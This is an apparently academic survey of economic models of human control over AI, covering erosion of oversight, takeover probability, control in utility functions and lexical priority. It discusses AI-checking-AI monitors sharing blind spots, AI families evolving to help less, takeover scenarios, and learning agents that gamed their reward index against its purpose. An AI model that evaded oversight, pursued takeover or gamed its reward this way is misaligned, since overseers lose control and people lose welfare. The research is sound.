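E is the human effort to steer and check AI, and it takes the place of r. Δm measures how far the set of tasks AI can do cheaply exceeds the set people can afford to check, and η measures how sensitive alignment is to this gap. If oversight stops while the gap persists, alignment decays exponentially, as h does without recovery.

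The comparison suggests that a constant φ may be too optimistic. The gap widens as computing power grows, so erosion would speed up. Recovery can also add to erosion, because an expert's corrections to an AI system become training data that helps the next system do her job. Firms may respond to expensive human checking by using AI to check AI, which makes the gap look smaller. But two systems with similar training share blind spots, so both miss the same errors. An official measure of h could then stay high while actual control fell. These conclusions follow from the assumptions of a theoretical model and don't provide a numerical estimate of φ.

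*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines whether AI systems would keep serving people. In its model, families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure compete for resources, and the families that reproduce fastest become more common. Helping people takes resources that a system could otherwise use to copy itself. Helping can still be an advantage, because a single fault can disable a whole family, and people may then restore the systems that helped them.

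If such faults occur in 2% of training cycles, helping uses 5% of a system's resources, and people never restore the wrong systems, competition favors families whose members help 40% of the time. The favored rate of helping falls as AI becomes able to restore itself, and it reaches zero once AI's capacity to do so is about 41% of the human capacity.

People can also refuse to deploy systems that don't help. Strict rules of this kind can establish alignment, but if the rules end and nothing else rewards helpful behavior, competition gradually erodes that alignment. A training cycle takes between three months and a year, so dozens of AI generations pass within one human generation. An estimate of φ made while the rules were in force would therefore be too low for the years after they ended.

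The model also gives a reason to expect a threshold in r. Checking which AI systems behave well takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is better off leaving the work to others. Even if checkers receive some private reward, checking survives only if enough people already do it. If too few do, AI systems help less, people have even less reason to check, and checking dies out.

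The recovery rate also depends on when people step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who either directs a project herself with AI assistance or leaves it to an autonomous AI. Directing it herself costs more but is more reliable, and each handover also has a cost. Errors come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then be misled further by the output. The supervisor therefore has reason to take over after a recent error and to hand the project back after a period without errors.

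Yan and colleagues studied records of AI agents at work to see whether errors cluster. In 78 coding sessions held out for testing, a statistical model that included the history of errors predicted the timing and type of later ones better than a model without it. A second dataset, with about 9,000 decisions, was consistent with this result. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and their error labels are provisional. In simulations, a supervisor who switched between the two arrangements did better than one who stuck to either. Permanent human direction produced the best final quality but had the highest cost.

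In a growth model, r would then be partly a choice, and the best r could be well below its maximum because taking back control is costly. But the model tracks the project's quality and recent errors, not the supervisor's skill. If her skill faded as experience does in the equation for S, she would be least able to take over after a long run without errors, just as a cluster of errors began.

### Control as protection

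If people value control only because it helps to keep them alive, and not for itself, the planner needs no new term in utility. The modeler only has to let the extinction hazard rise as control falls:

δ(h) = δ₀ + δ₁·(1 − h).

Suppose δ₀ is 1% and δ₁ is 4%, so that the hazard is 1% a year with full control and 5% with none. Jones's rule still gives the best time to stop, but it uses the hazard at that moment: v(c) = g/δ(h). As AI runs, the value of life v rises because people get richer, and g/δ(h) falls because losing control raises the hazard. With γ = 2 and no recovery, the two are equal after 1.8 years instead of 4.5. Consumption ends up 20% higher than today instead of 57%, people keep 91% of their control instead of 80%, and the probability of extinction is about 2% instead of 4%. The planner uses much less AI even though utility still depends only on consumption.

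Jones also assumes that the danger ends when AI stops. A society that had lost control might remain exposed, for example because nobody could dismantle the systems already in place. Let this lingering hazard be m·(1 − h) a year, so that m is the hazard when people have lost all control. At the start, a year of AI use raises expected welfare by g/v − δ₀, or 0.67%. It also lowers h by φ, which raises the hazard by φ·m in every later year and reduces expected welfare by φ·m/ρ. With a discount rate of 2%, the loss exceeds the gain once m is above just 0.27%, and a planner would then use no AI at all.

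The discount rate dropped out of Jones's original rule, but here it matters a great deal. At a rate of 1%, the planner gives up AI once m exceeds 0.13%. But if people regain lost control at r = 2% a year after AI stops, the lingering hazard fades, the loss from it falls to φ·m/(ρ + r), and the first limit doubles to 0.53%.

Growiec and Prettner treat control as protection too, but with a single step instead of a slope. In their scenarios, AI poses no extinction risk unless it takes over. The probability of doom is

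p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [ p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄ ],

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset, and p₄ that its goals start out well but it cannot correct them later. If all four are 50%, the result is 19%. Since p₂ multiplies everything else, halving the chance of a takeover halves the risk.

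They also consider a hazard that builds up gradually after a takeover and depends on consumption. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their planner accepts a takeover only if this hazard never exceeds roughly 0.009% a year. Two societies with the same consumption face the same hazard, however much influence people have in each. If the hazard depends on h instead, a society can reduce it by lowering φ, perhaps by paying for more human oversight, without giving up as much growth.

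Treating control only as protection works poorly when the harm is slow, because discounting makes distant deaths count for little. With the same parameters, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a takeover certain to end in human extinction, provided the extinction came at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare that far away counts for only 0.3% as much as welfare today. The protective motive also disappears if AI is safe. The planner then again runs AI for ever, and h falls as far as the equation of motion allows.

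### The case against smooth erosion

Under the equation of motion, h follows a smooth curve. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that history is full of unexpected turns and that gradual accounts of AI risk, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave them out. In these accounts, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and society moves gradually towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects some people to organize against AI, others to organize against those who do, and countries to take different courses.

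He also stresses that people act on their beliefs about a situation, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before any such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

The recovery term captures a little of this, since people take back more control when they have lost more. But it depends only on past losses, and Jedlička argues that people also respond to losses they expect. Fear of disempowerment could raise r, or lead governments to reduce a, while h was still high. Emotional attachment to AI systems could lower r.

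Jedlička offers his historical cases mainly as illustrations and does not estimate how often resistance succeeds, so his argument doesn't show that control will erode more slowly than the smooth curve suggests. It does give a planner reason to look beyond the average path. Suppose control erodes at 4% a year instead of 5%, but each year also brings a 2% chance of a political crisis in which people lose half of their remaining control. If control doesn't recover while AI runs, average control after four and a half years is 80%, the same as with steady 5% erosion. With a threshold at h = 0.5, the smooth path carries no risk of permanent loss in that time, while the uneven path carries a risk of almost 9%.

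## Control as a term in utility

A planner who values control only as protection stops caring about it once AI is safe. To give control a value of its own, a modeler can add it to utility. In the worked example, utility in each year becomes

u(c, h) = 7 − 1/c + ω·h,

where 7 − 1/c is the utility of consumption, as before, and ω is the control weight. At today's consumption, utility is 6 + ω with full control and 6 with none.

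The weight ω determines what share of present consumption people would permanently give up to keep full control instead of having none. If ω is 1, losing all control lowers utility by one unit. Halving consumption does the same, because 7 − 1/c falls from 6 to 5 when c falls from 1 to 0.5, so people with this weight would give up half of their consumption. In general, the share is ω/(1 + ω), which is a third at ω = 0.5 and two-thirds at ω = 2.

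### The best stopping point

Suppose first that AI cannot kill anyone and that people never regain the control they lose. As in the simple model of Jones, all the effects arrive at once. With consumption of exp(gT) and a control share of exp(−φT), the planner maximizes

7 − exp(−gT) + ω·exp(−φT).

Running AI slightly longer adds g·exp(−gT) of utility through consumption and takes away ωφ·exp(−φT) through control. The planner stops when the two are equal, and solving for T gives

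T = ln(g/(ωφ)) / (g − φ).

This formula requires ωφ to be less than g, because otherwise AI use does more harm than good from the start. It also requires φ to be less than g, so that the value of further growth shrinks faster than the harm from further erosion and an initial gain eventually turns into a loss.

With g = 10% and φ = 5%, the best plans are:

| Control weight ω | Share of present consumption people would give up for full control | Years of AI use T | Consumption (today = 1) | Control left |
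|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 41.6 | 64 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27.7 | 16 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 13.9 | 4 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 5.8 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Without the control term, this planner would never stop running AI. With ω = 1, the planner stops after 13.9 years, when people consume four times as much as today and have lost half of their control. Their utility is then 7 − 1/4 + 1/2 = 7.25, slightly higher than at the start. People with full control would reach the same utility with only a third more consumption than today. If AI ran forever, utility would approach 7, the same as without any AI.

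Each halving of the weight ω adds another 13.9 years to the best period of AI use, so the result is sensitive to errors in ω. Faster growth shortens this period because people get rich sooner, and more growth is then worth little to them compared with the control they still have. At g = 20% and ω = 1, the planner stops after 9.2 years, with consumption at 6.3 times its present level and 63% of control intact.

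### Log utility and fast erosion

Under log utility, no finite weight on control stops deployment for good. Each year of AI adds 0.1 units of utility however rich people already are, while losing control can never lower utility by more than ω in total. If ω = 10, people would rather live on a 22,000th of their present consumption than lose all control. A short period of AI use makes them worse off, but after about 99 years consumption has grown some 20,000-fold and the gains exceed the loss. From then on, people are better off than they would have been without AI.

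With γ = 2, growth can add at most one unit of utility, so any weight on human control above 1 rules out running AI for ever. The choice of γ, which determined how much extinction risk Jones's planner would accept, also determines whether enough growth can compensate for losing human control.

A different problem arises when control erodes faster than consumption grows. Suppose φ is 20%, g is 10% and ω is 0.9. Welfare starts at 6.9 and falls to about 6.7 after six years of AI use, because the extra consumption doesn't make up for the lost control. By then people have little control left to lose, but consumption keeps growing. Welfare returns to 6.9 after 22 years and then approaches 7. The best plan is to run AI forever. If ω is 1.1, welfare starts at 7.1, which no amount of AI use can match, so the best plan is to use none.

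When φ exceeds g, a moderate amount of AI is therefore never best. The planner runs AI forever if ω is below 1 and never starts if ω is above 1. With ω = 0.9, a government that tried a little AI and continued only if welfare improved would stop at once, although the best plan in the model is to continue. The result relies on the simplifying assumptions that people never regain lost control and that all the effects arrive together, so nobody has to live through the bad years in the middle.

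### Restoring the risk of extinction

If AI also carries Jones's extinction hazard of 1% a year, and φ is again 5%, the planner weighs one gain against two losses. At the start, a year of AI use adds consumption worth 0.10 units of utility. The extinction hazard subtracts δ · (6 + ω), because death removes the value of both consumption and control. The erosion of control subtracts ωφ.

If ω is zero, the losses are 0.06 and the planner uses AI for four and a half years, as in Jones's original result. At ω = 0.5, the losses are 0.09 and the planner stops after 1.1 years, when the small remaining gain has disappeared. By then consumption is 12% higher than today, people have 95% of their control, and the probability of extinction is about 1%. At ω = 1, the losses are 0.12 and the planner uses no AI.

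The cutoff is ω = 0.67, which corresponds to giving up 40% of present consumption for full control. Without the hazard, the cutoff was 2. The hazard lowers it this much because it offsets more than half of the initial gain from growth, so even a modest concern for control can offset the rest.

### Whether wealth can make up for lost control

Adding ω·h to utility assumes that losing control hurts rich people as much as poor ones. A modeler could instead assume that wealth reduces the harm. Economists have studied the same choice in models of climate damage, where it matters a great deal.

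*Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011) compares two utility functions, both with a risk aversion of 2. In the multiplicative one, a given amount of warming does the same harm as losing a fixed percentage of consumption, however rich people are. In the additive one, warming subtracts a fixed amount of utility, so people would give up a larger percentage of their consumption to avoid it as they get richer. The two functions give identical results at present consumption.

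Weitzman sets both the multiplicative and the additive function so that two degrees of warming would cost 2% of consumption today. He then assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year for 150 years and that future welfare is not discounted. To prevent four degrees of warming at the end of that time, people today would pay 0.4% of their consumption with the multiplicative function and 7.5% with the additive one. With the multiplicative function, they would pay 7.5% to prevent 18 degrees.

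A third option is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one good with another. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson 2008) uses such a function for material and environmental goods, with an elasticity of 0.5. When the relative price of environmental goods rises by 1%, people buy only 0.5% less of them relative to material goods. Weitzman shows that this function is equivalent to his additive one when risk aversion is 2 and environmental quality falls with temperature as Sterner and Persson assume. The equivalence does not hold if the control share h replaces the environmental good. The loss then grows without limit as h approaches zero, so no amount of material goods can make up for losing all control.

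All of these functions can describe control. The table uses ω = 1, g = 10%, φ = 5% and no extinction risk. Each function gives a utility of 6 today and puts the same value on the first small loss of control.

| How control enters | Utility | Years of AI use | Consumption | Control left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 − 1/c + h | 13.9 | 4 | 50% |
| Multiplicative | 7 − (2 − h)/c | No limit | No limit | None |
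| Constant elasticity of 0.5 | 8 − 1/c − 1/h | 4.6 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Constant elasticity of 1 | 8 − 2/√(c·h) | No limit | No limit | None |

With the multiplicative function, losing all control is as bad as losing half of consumption at any level of wealth. Seven years of 10% growth make up for that loss, and further growth is a net gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, the planner stops using AI in a third of the time it takes with the additive function. All four planners initially find AI worth using and differ only in when they stop.

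A risk of extinction narrows the gap between the two functions. With a 1% hazard, ω = 0.5 and the same utility today, the planner stops deployment after 2.2 years with the multiplicative function and after 1.1 years with the additive one. People are then only slightly richer than now, so the effect of wealth on the value of control matters less.

Sterner and Persson explain the effect of wealth through relative prices. If the economy produces ever more phones while clean water and wild species become scarcer, people will pay more for clean water and wild species. In their example, perhaps 5% of the population employed maids a century or two ago. Incomes have risen greatly since then, but the share has not, because maids' wages rose about as fast. In the additive model, human control also becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. With ω = 1, people would give up 1%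 of their consumption to regain one percentage point of control at today's consumption level, and 4% at four times that level.

Sterner and Persson tested their argument in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, by assuming that people get 10% of their utility from environmental goods. With Nordhaus's high discount rate and no change in relative prices, the best policy let carbon dioxide exceed 600 parts per million by the end of the century. Rising relative prices brought the figure down to about 450, close to the result with the much lower discount rate of the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. When Sterner and Persson raised the elasticity to one, the effect almost vanished. Drupp and Hänsel (2021) later used the same model in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* and found that relative prices raise the estimated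 damage from an extra ton of carbon by more than 50%.

Weitzman doubts that basic principles can settle which function is right. He considers the multiplicative function appropriate if warming mainly raises food prices and the need for air conditioning, and the additive function appropriate if it mainly harms health and biodiversity, which money does not easily replace. Losing control probably involves both kinds of loss. Someone whom a machine wrongly refuses a building permit might accept money instead, but it is hard to see what sum would compensate a population for being unable to change its government.

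Sterner and Persson expect goods that are hard to replace to dominate, because their share of total value grows as they become scarce. If control works the same way, the multiplicative function understates the loss over long periods, though it may describe most everyday decisions well.

### The Human Utility Factor

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes a multiplicative measure of how automation affects people. It multiplies agency by wellbeing and economic stability, so the index is zero if any of them is zero. Wellbeing depends on time for family and rest. Economic stability depends on output, inequality and employment. In simplified notation, the agency term is

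A = [1 − (1 − s)·H/55] · e · I.

H is the number of weekly working hours, out of 40, that automation takes over, and s is the share of those saved hours that people get back for family and rest. The number of hours a worker can freely allocate from Monday to Friday is 55. The employment rate is e, and I is 1 if wages reach a living wage and falls in proportion to wages below that.

The formula for agency includes hours, jobs and wages but no measure of decision-making. An employee with a living wage and plenty of free time scores well even if AI systems run her company and her country. The term therefore measures some conditions people need to exercise control, but not control itself.

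Kandasamy calculates the best amount of automation for three sets of policies. If people get back 10% of the saved hours, the value chosen for the United States, the best amount is zero. At 70%, a value inspired by Canada, it is about 20 hours a week. At 100%, the value for the Netherlands and Sweden, it is about 29 hours. Kandasamy concludes from this that redistribution matters more than the pace of automation.

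The paper also calculates a minimum value of s below which any automation reduces welfare, which the text gives as about 0.42 for the United States. The published formula gives 0.24 with the paper's own parameters. The formula is also inconsistent with the condition from which Kandasamy derives it, because it leaves out wellbeing. The wellbeing term equals 1 when there is no automation, but the minimum depends on how fast that term rises as automation begins. Solving the condition with wellbeing included gives about 0.20. The American value of 0.10 is below all three figures, so the advice against automation there still holds. A country with a value of 0.3 would be advised against automation under the 0.42 figure but not under the other two.

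Kandasamy also ran simulations with learning agents, programs that found their strategies by trial and error, with the index as their reward. In the American case, they mostly automated between 30 and 40 hours a week. Wellbeing more than doubled while agency fell from 0.95 to around 0.7, and the index reached 1.4 to 1.7, compared with 0.9 for the optimum Kandasamy had calculated. People had much more free time, but their wages were below the living wage, so the agents' high scores defeated the purpose of the index. Kandasamy proposes enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately, regardless of the index.

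The problem extends beyond the learning agents' behavior to the paper's recommendations. At the 20 hours of automation recommended for Canada, the paper's wage formula puts pay at 72% of its original level, below the living wage of 85%. At the 29 hours recommended for the Netherlands and Sweden, pay falls to 59%. Multiplying the terms of the utility function rules out a complete loss of agency, but still allows a 30% loss if wellbeing rises by 43%. Anyone who considers some minimum of control essential would need to add a separate limit.

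### Autonomy in the theory of markets

These models assume a planner who knows the value of control and acts on it. In practice, markets would determine many of the choices about AI. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, the market outcome is Pareto efficient if people take prices as given and a market exists for everything that matters to them. Pareto efficient means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

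In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) extends this theorem to economies in which people value autonomy and AI systems act for them. Each person's welfare is W(x, r, s), where x is her consumption, r is the rights that protect her autonomy, and s is the institutions that govern delegation, manipulation and the checking of claims. Perrier includes r and s because people value having real options and because what they gain from a purchase depends on whether they chose it freely. For example, satisfying a desire that an advertiser implanted is worth less than satisfying one of their own.

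The extended theorem has seven conditions:

1. Before trading starts, society has settled whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, a legal owner or institutional protection.
3. An AI system that acts for someone pursues her welfare, or the arrangement fully accounts for any difference between its goals and hers.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs, desires or autonomy without paying for it or facing regulation.
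5. Buyers can verify the origin, quality and alignment of what they buy, and know who is liable for it.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best option they can afford.
7. Welfare changes smoothly, and a small change in what a person buys could always make her slightly better off.

If all seven hold, the market outcome is efficient in autonomy as well as in consumption. The proof follows the classical one. Suppose some other feasible outcome made one person better off and nobody worse off. She could not have afforded her part of it, or she would have chosen it already, and everyone else's part must cost at least as much as what they have now. The alternative would then cost more in total than anything the economy can produce, which contradicts the assumption that it is feasible.

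Perrier uses the theorem mainly to identify what goes wrong when one of its conditions fails. For example, an AI shopping assistant that has learned its owner's tastes imperfectly may buy things she would not have chosen, even though every market clears. If the assistant's valuation of a purchase never differs from hers by more than five dollars, she loses at most ten dollars of value, provided the two valuations use the same scale. An AI company that shapes its customers' desires, by contrast, imposes a cost that no price reflects, much as a polluting factory does. Perrier suggests similar remedies, such as taxes, liability and regulation.

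Very few real markets for AI services are likely to meet all seven conditions. When a market fails one, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, though the outcome may still be efficient. A planner also can't use the theorem to decide how long to run AI. It compares outcomes under the same institutions, but much of the loss of control happens when institutions change, as when courts lose the ability to check machine decisions. A society that had lost most of its control could still fully satisfy the theorem. Perrier makes a strong case for including autonomy in welfare but does not estimate its weight.

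### Counting control twice

An economist could object that utility already represents everything people care about. If people value control, their preferences already reflect it, and adding ω·h counts it twice. Perrier accepts part of this objection. Autonomy can enter people's welfare like any other good, as long as their preferences are stable, well informed and free from manipulation.

The objection is sound for utility in the abstract, but the utility functions in growth models usually contain only consumption. For example, the planner in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, maximizes the utility of a representative household in an otherwise standard growth framework. A function of consumption alone cannot represent a preference for control. Consider a baker who runs her own shop although a factory would pay her more. Her choice shows how much she values making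 her own decisions, but in a consumption-only model she is worse off because her income is lower.

Double counting can still enter through the numbers that go into the model. Jones sets the utility of being alive from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Those Americans have today's level of control, and whatever it adds to their lives is already part of what they will pay. A modeler who keeps Jones's constant of 7 and adds ω·h on top therefore makes life worth too much and the planner too afraid of extinction. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for lost control instead:

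u(c, h) = 7 − 1/c − ω·(1 − h).

Utility today is then 6 for any ω, as in Jones's model. Without a risk of extinction, this correction changes nothing, because a constant does not affect the best stopping point. With a 1% hazard, it extends the best period of AI use from 1.1 years to 1.7 at ω = 0.5, and raises the weight at which the planner uses no AI from 0.67 to 0.8.

Under log utility, the correction can reverse the planner's decision. With a 1% hazard and ω = 1, the uncorrected planner uses no AI, while the corrected one uses it for 43 years, three years longer than a planner who does not value control. People who have lost nearly all control have less to lose by dying, so the corrected planner is more willing to risk their lives.

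The control term can also overlap with the extinction hazard if a modeler lets the hazard rise as control falls. If a survey asked people what they would pay to keep control, some would be thinking of their own safety. The weight ω should cover only what they would still pay if they knew that AI was harmless.

Perrier's second reply applies even if the modeler avoids all these overlaps. Autonomy is something people want, but it is also a condition for forming preferences that deserve to count. Suppose ω is 1 and, over several years, AI companions and advisers persuade people to care only half as much about control. If the planner adopts the new weight of 0.5, the best period of AI use without extinction risk doubles from 13.9 years to 27.7, although AI has become no safer or more productive. To avoid rewarding this persuasion, the planner would have to use the weight people gave to control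 before AI began to influence them.

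## Absolute priority of control over consumption

With a control weight, even one as high as ω = 100, the planner would give up a little human control for enough consumption. Anyone who thinks that no gain in consumption can justify any loss of control needs a different rule, such as lexicographic priority, which compares plans on consumption only when they tie on control.

Suppose the planner can choose among three plans:

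| Plan | Control share | Consumption (today = 1) | Rank under absolute priority | Rank with ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 89% | 100 | 3 | 1 |

Plans A and B tie on control, so they are ranked by consumption. Plan C makes people a hundred times richer than they are today but ranks last because it has one percentage point less control. With additive utility and ω = 1, Plan C would rank first.

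### Why no utility function fits

A utility function represents a ranking by giving better options higher numbers. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no such function exists for a lexicographic ranking of two quantities that vary continuously.

Suppose there were such a function, U(h, c). At any control share h, consumption of 2 is better than consumption of 1, so there is a gap between U(h, 1) and U(h, 2). At any higher control share, even consumption of 1 is better than consumption of 2 at h, so the gap there lies entirely above the first one. Every control share therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every control share could be matched with a different fraction. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be arranged in one endless list, while no list can include every number between 0 and 1.

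The proof fails if control comes in steps. Suppose officials measure it only in whole percentage points and consumption never falls below today's level. The additive utility function with ω = 100, 7 − 1/c + 100h, then reproduces the ranking exactly, because one percentage point of control adds 1 and any increase in consumption adds less than 1. Under log utility, no weight is large enough, because utility rises without limit as consumption grows.

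Without such steps, tiny errors in measuring control can reverse the ranking. Plan C ranks last if its control share is 89.9999% but first if it is exactly 90%. The planner would have to know h perfectly, although reasonable estimates of it can differ by tens of percentage points.

The planner also has to compare risky plans, normally by averaging utility over the possible outcomes. One option is to give any loss of control a utility of minus infinity. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates the problem with this approach using a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a minute chance. If death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest.

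The alternative is to give each outcome a list of numbers, which here would be the control share and the utility of consumption. The planner picks the plan with the highest average control across all possible outcomes and uses average consumption utility only to break ties. A plan with a 1% chance of losing all control averages 99% control, so it beats a plan with a 20% chance, which averages 80%.

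This method violates the continuity axiom of standard decision theory. Under that axiom, if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. In the table, some gamble between B and C would have to be exactly as good as A. No gamble is, because any chance of C brings average control below 90%, and without that chance the gamble is simply B.

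### Rawls's priority of liberty

The term "lexical priority" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed two principles for a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the right to vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second governs inequalities of income and position. The first takes priority, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only to protect liberty. It may not take away some people's votes to make the economy grow faster, even if those people would gain from the growth.

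Rawls's priority of liberty applies only once a society is rich enough for people to exercise their liberties effectively. A poorer society may accept less liberty if that is necessary to reach a stage at which everyone can enjoy the full set. He later added that meeting people's basic needs may have to come before either principle. He also noted that a principle with absolute priority must make limited demands that a society can meet in full, or the principles below it would never apply. He thought a strict ordering could be a good approximation in favorable circumstances, though he did not think it could be right in general.

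The control share h does not meet the condition about limited demands. Rawls's liberties form a short list, and a country can secure all of them, whereas h falls whenever people lose control of any consequential decision, even one about a single building permit. Rawls's theory could support giving priority to the power to elect and remove a government, but not to h as a whole.

One of Rawls's original arguments was that as people get richer, further wealth matters less to them compared with liberty. This is a reason to give up more consumption for control as wealth rises, as in the additive model, but not to give up unlimited consumption for even the smallest gain in control. He dropped the argument in his revised edition and relied instead on people's interest in being free to form and change their aims.

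### What priority does to the worked example

In the worked example, any period of AI use leaves the control share below 1, so a planner who gives control absolute priority uses no AI. This holds for any growth rate g, any risk aversion γ and any φ above zero. At φ = 5%, one day of AI at full speed reduces control by about 0.014%, and the planner would refuse it even if it made everyone a thousand times richer.

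Recovery does not change this, because h never quite returns to 1 after AI stops. At every later date, control is still slightly lower than it would have been without AI.

The planner can still approve uses of AI that leave control unchanged, such as better weather forecasts for farmers who decide for themselves when to plant. If these uses raised consumption by 2% a year and posed no danger, the planner would run them forever and consumption would double every 35 years. If they carry any extinction hazard, the planner's approval depends on how it counts death. When death counts as a complete loss of control, even a tiny hazard rules them out. When only the survivors' control counts, the planner would accept almost certain extinction to give any survivors slightly more control.

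Absolute priority can also require a planner to adopt more AI. Suppose a society has used AI for four and a half years, bringing control to 80% and consumption to 1.57. A new AI system that helps citizens find and overturn bad machine decisions would raise control to 81%, but running it would halve consumption. Under absolute priority, the planner has to adopt it. With additive utility, the planner would do so only if ω were above about 64, meaning that people would give up more than 98% of today's consumption for full control.

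If another such system offered a further hundredth of a percentage point in exchange for half of the remaining consumption, the planner would have to adopt that too. The planner could stop only when poverty began to reduce control, for example because the courts could no longer pay their judges. Rawls's condition that a society must first be rich enough rules out such sacrifices.

### The objection from risk

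So far, the planner has known what each plan does to control. Philosophers have argued that absolute priority breaks down without that knowledge. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended it to every theory that ranks one good absolutely above another. Applied to control, the argument has six premises:

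1. A certain loss of control outweighs any gain in consumption.
2. In practice, nobody is certain whether an action will cost people control. There is only a probability p that it will.
3. The priority must therefore apply whenever p is above 0, only when p is 1, or whenever p exceeds some threshold t in between.
4. If it applies whenever p is above 0, consumption never matters.
5. If it applies only when p is 1, control never takes priority.
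6. If there is a threshold, actions that are acceptable separately become unacceptable together.

Huemer concludes that no good should have absolute priority over another.

The fourth premise holds because two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk. If one way of using AI in hospitals is one in a trillion more likely than another to make people lose control, the planner must reject it, even if it would save far more money. Using no AI may not be the safest choice, since a country without AI might be easier to invade. The planner would have to look for the plan with the smallest risk to control and ignore everything else. Averaging lists of numbers leads to the same result, because any extra risk lowers average control.

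The fifth premise is hard to dispute, because almost nothing is certain. Smith and Jackson support the sixth with an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Under your moral theory, you should kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is unaware of the danger. For each skier, the probability of being unaware is just below the threshold above which you must not shoot. You should therefore shoot the first, and you should shoot the second, but you must not shoot both, because the probability that at least one is unaware is above the threshold.

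The threshold causes the opposite problem when the priority requires an action. Huemer imagines a donor who ranks great art absolutely above relieving poverty. Each of two artists has a slightly less than t chance of producing a masterpiece if the donor supports them. The donor should give to the poor when considering each gift separately, but to the artists when considering both gifts together. A planner with a similar threshold could find that neither of two programs to restore control is worth its cost, but that the two together are worth any cost.

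### A thousand small risks

The conflict grows with the number of risks. Suppose a government is considering 1,000 uses of AI. Each would raise consumption by 0.1% and has an independent 0.01% probability of permanently ending human control. People would keep the consumption gains even if they lost control. The government's threshold is 1%.

Every use is a hundred times safer than the threshold requires, but the probability that at least one of them ends human control is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The outcome depends on how the government applies its priority:

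| Rule | Uses approved | Consumption (today = 1) | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any risk | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Refuse only a certain loss | 1,000 | 2.7 | 9.5% |
| Threshold of 1% for each use | 1,000 | 2.7 | 9.5% |
| Threshold of 1% for all uses together | 100 | 1.1 | 1% |
| No priority, control weight ω = 5 | 770 | 2.2 | 7.4% |

The last row is Huemer's own solution. A sure loss of control has a large but finite weight, and a probability p of that loss has p times that weight. Small risks then add up without contradiction. The planner in that row would give up 83% of today's consumption to keep full control, but would also accept a 7.4% chance of losing it, which some people would consider far too high. A weight of 10 or more would rule out every use.

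### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is to apply the threshold to the total risk, as in the fourth row. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) describes a rule of this kind by the philosopher Patrick Hawley, under which the decision-maker first discards every option whose risk is above the threshold, then chooses among the rest by some other standard. With this rule, the government would approve 100 uses and refuse the 101st, although that use is as safe and useful as the others.

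Huemer objects that it is unclear whose risks belong in the total. If ten governments each approve 100 uses, each stays below the 1% limit, but the world faces a 9.5% risk. If the limit covers the world, the first government can use all of it and leave nothing for the other nine. A single planner for the whole world avoids this problem but still has to choose the period the limit covers. A 1% limit for all time would rule out every risky use after the first hundred, while a 1% yearly limit would mean the risk over a century could reach 63%.

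Another reply limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argue that only individuals have rights, so a doctor may treat many patients if the risk to each is small enough, even though the treatment will probably harm someone. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% for each person, the soldier must let the computer destroy a city.

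Limits for each person might help when different AI uses threaten different people, but not when every use threatens everyone's control, because each person then faces the whole 9.5% risk. Lee-Stronach makes the same point with a patient who needs three drugs, each safe enough by itself.

A third group of replies would let the planner ignore very small risks. Martin Smith shows that a simple probability limit fails because its result depends on how outcomes are grouped. In his example, ten of 10 million pills are poisonous, the rest cure headaches, and any risk below one in 5 million may be ignored. The chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and all ten may be ignored. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that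 ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously harms rational decision-making.

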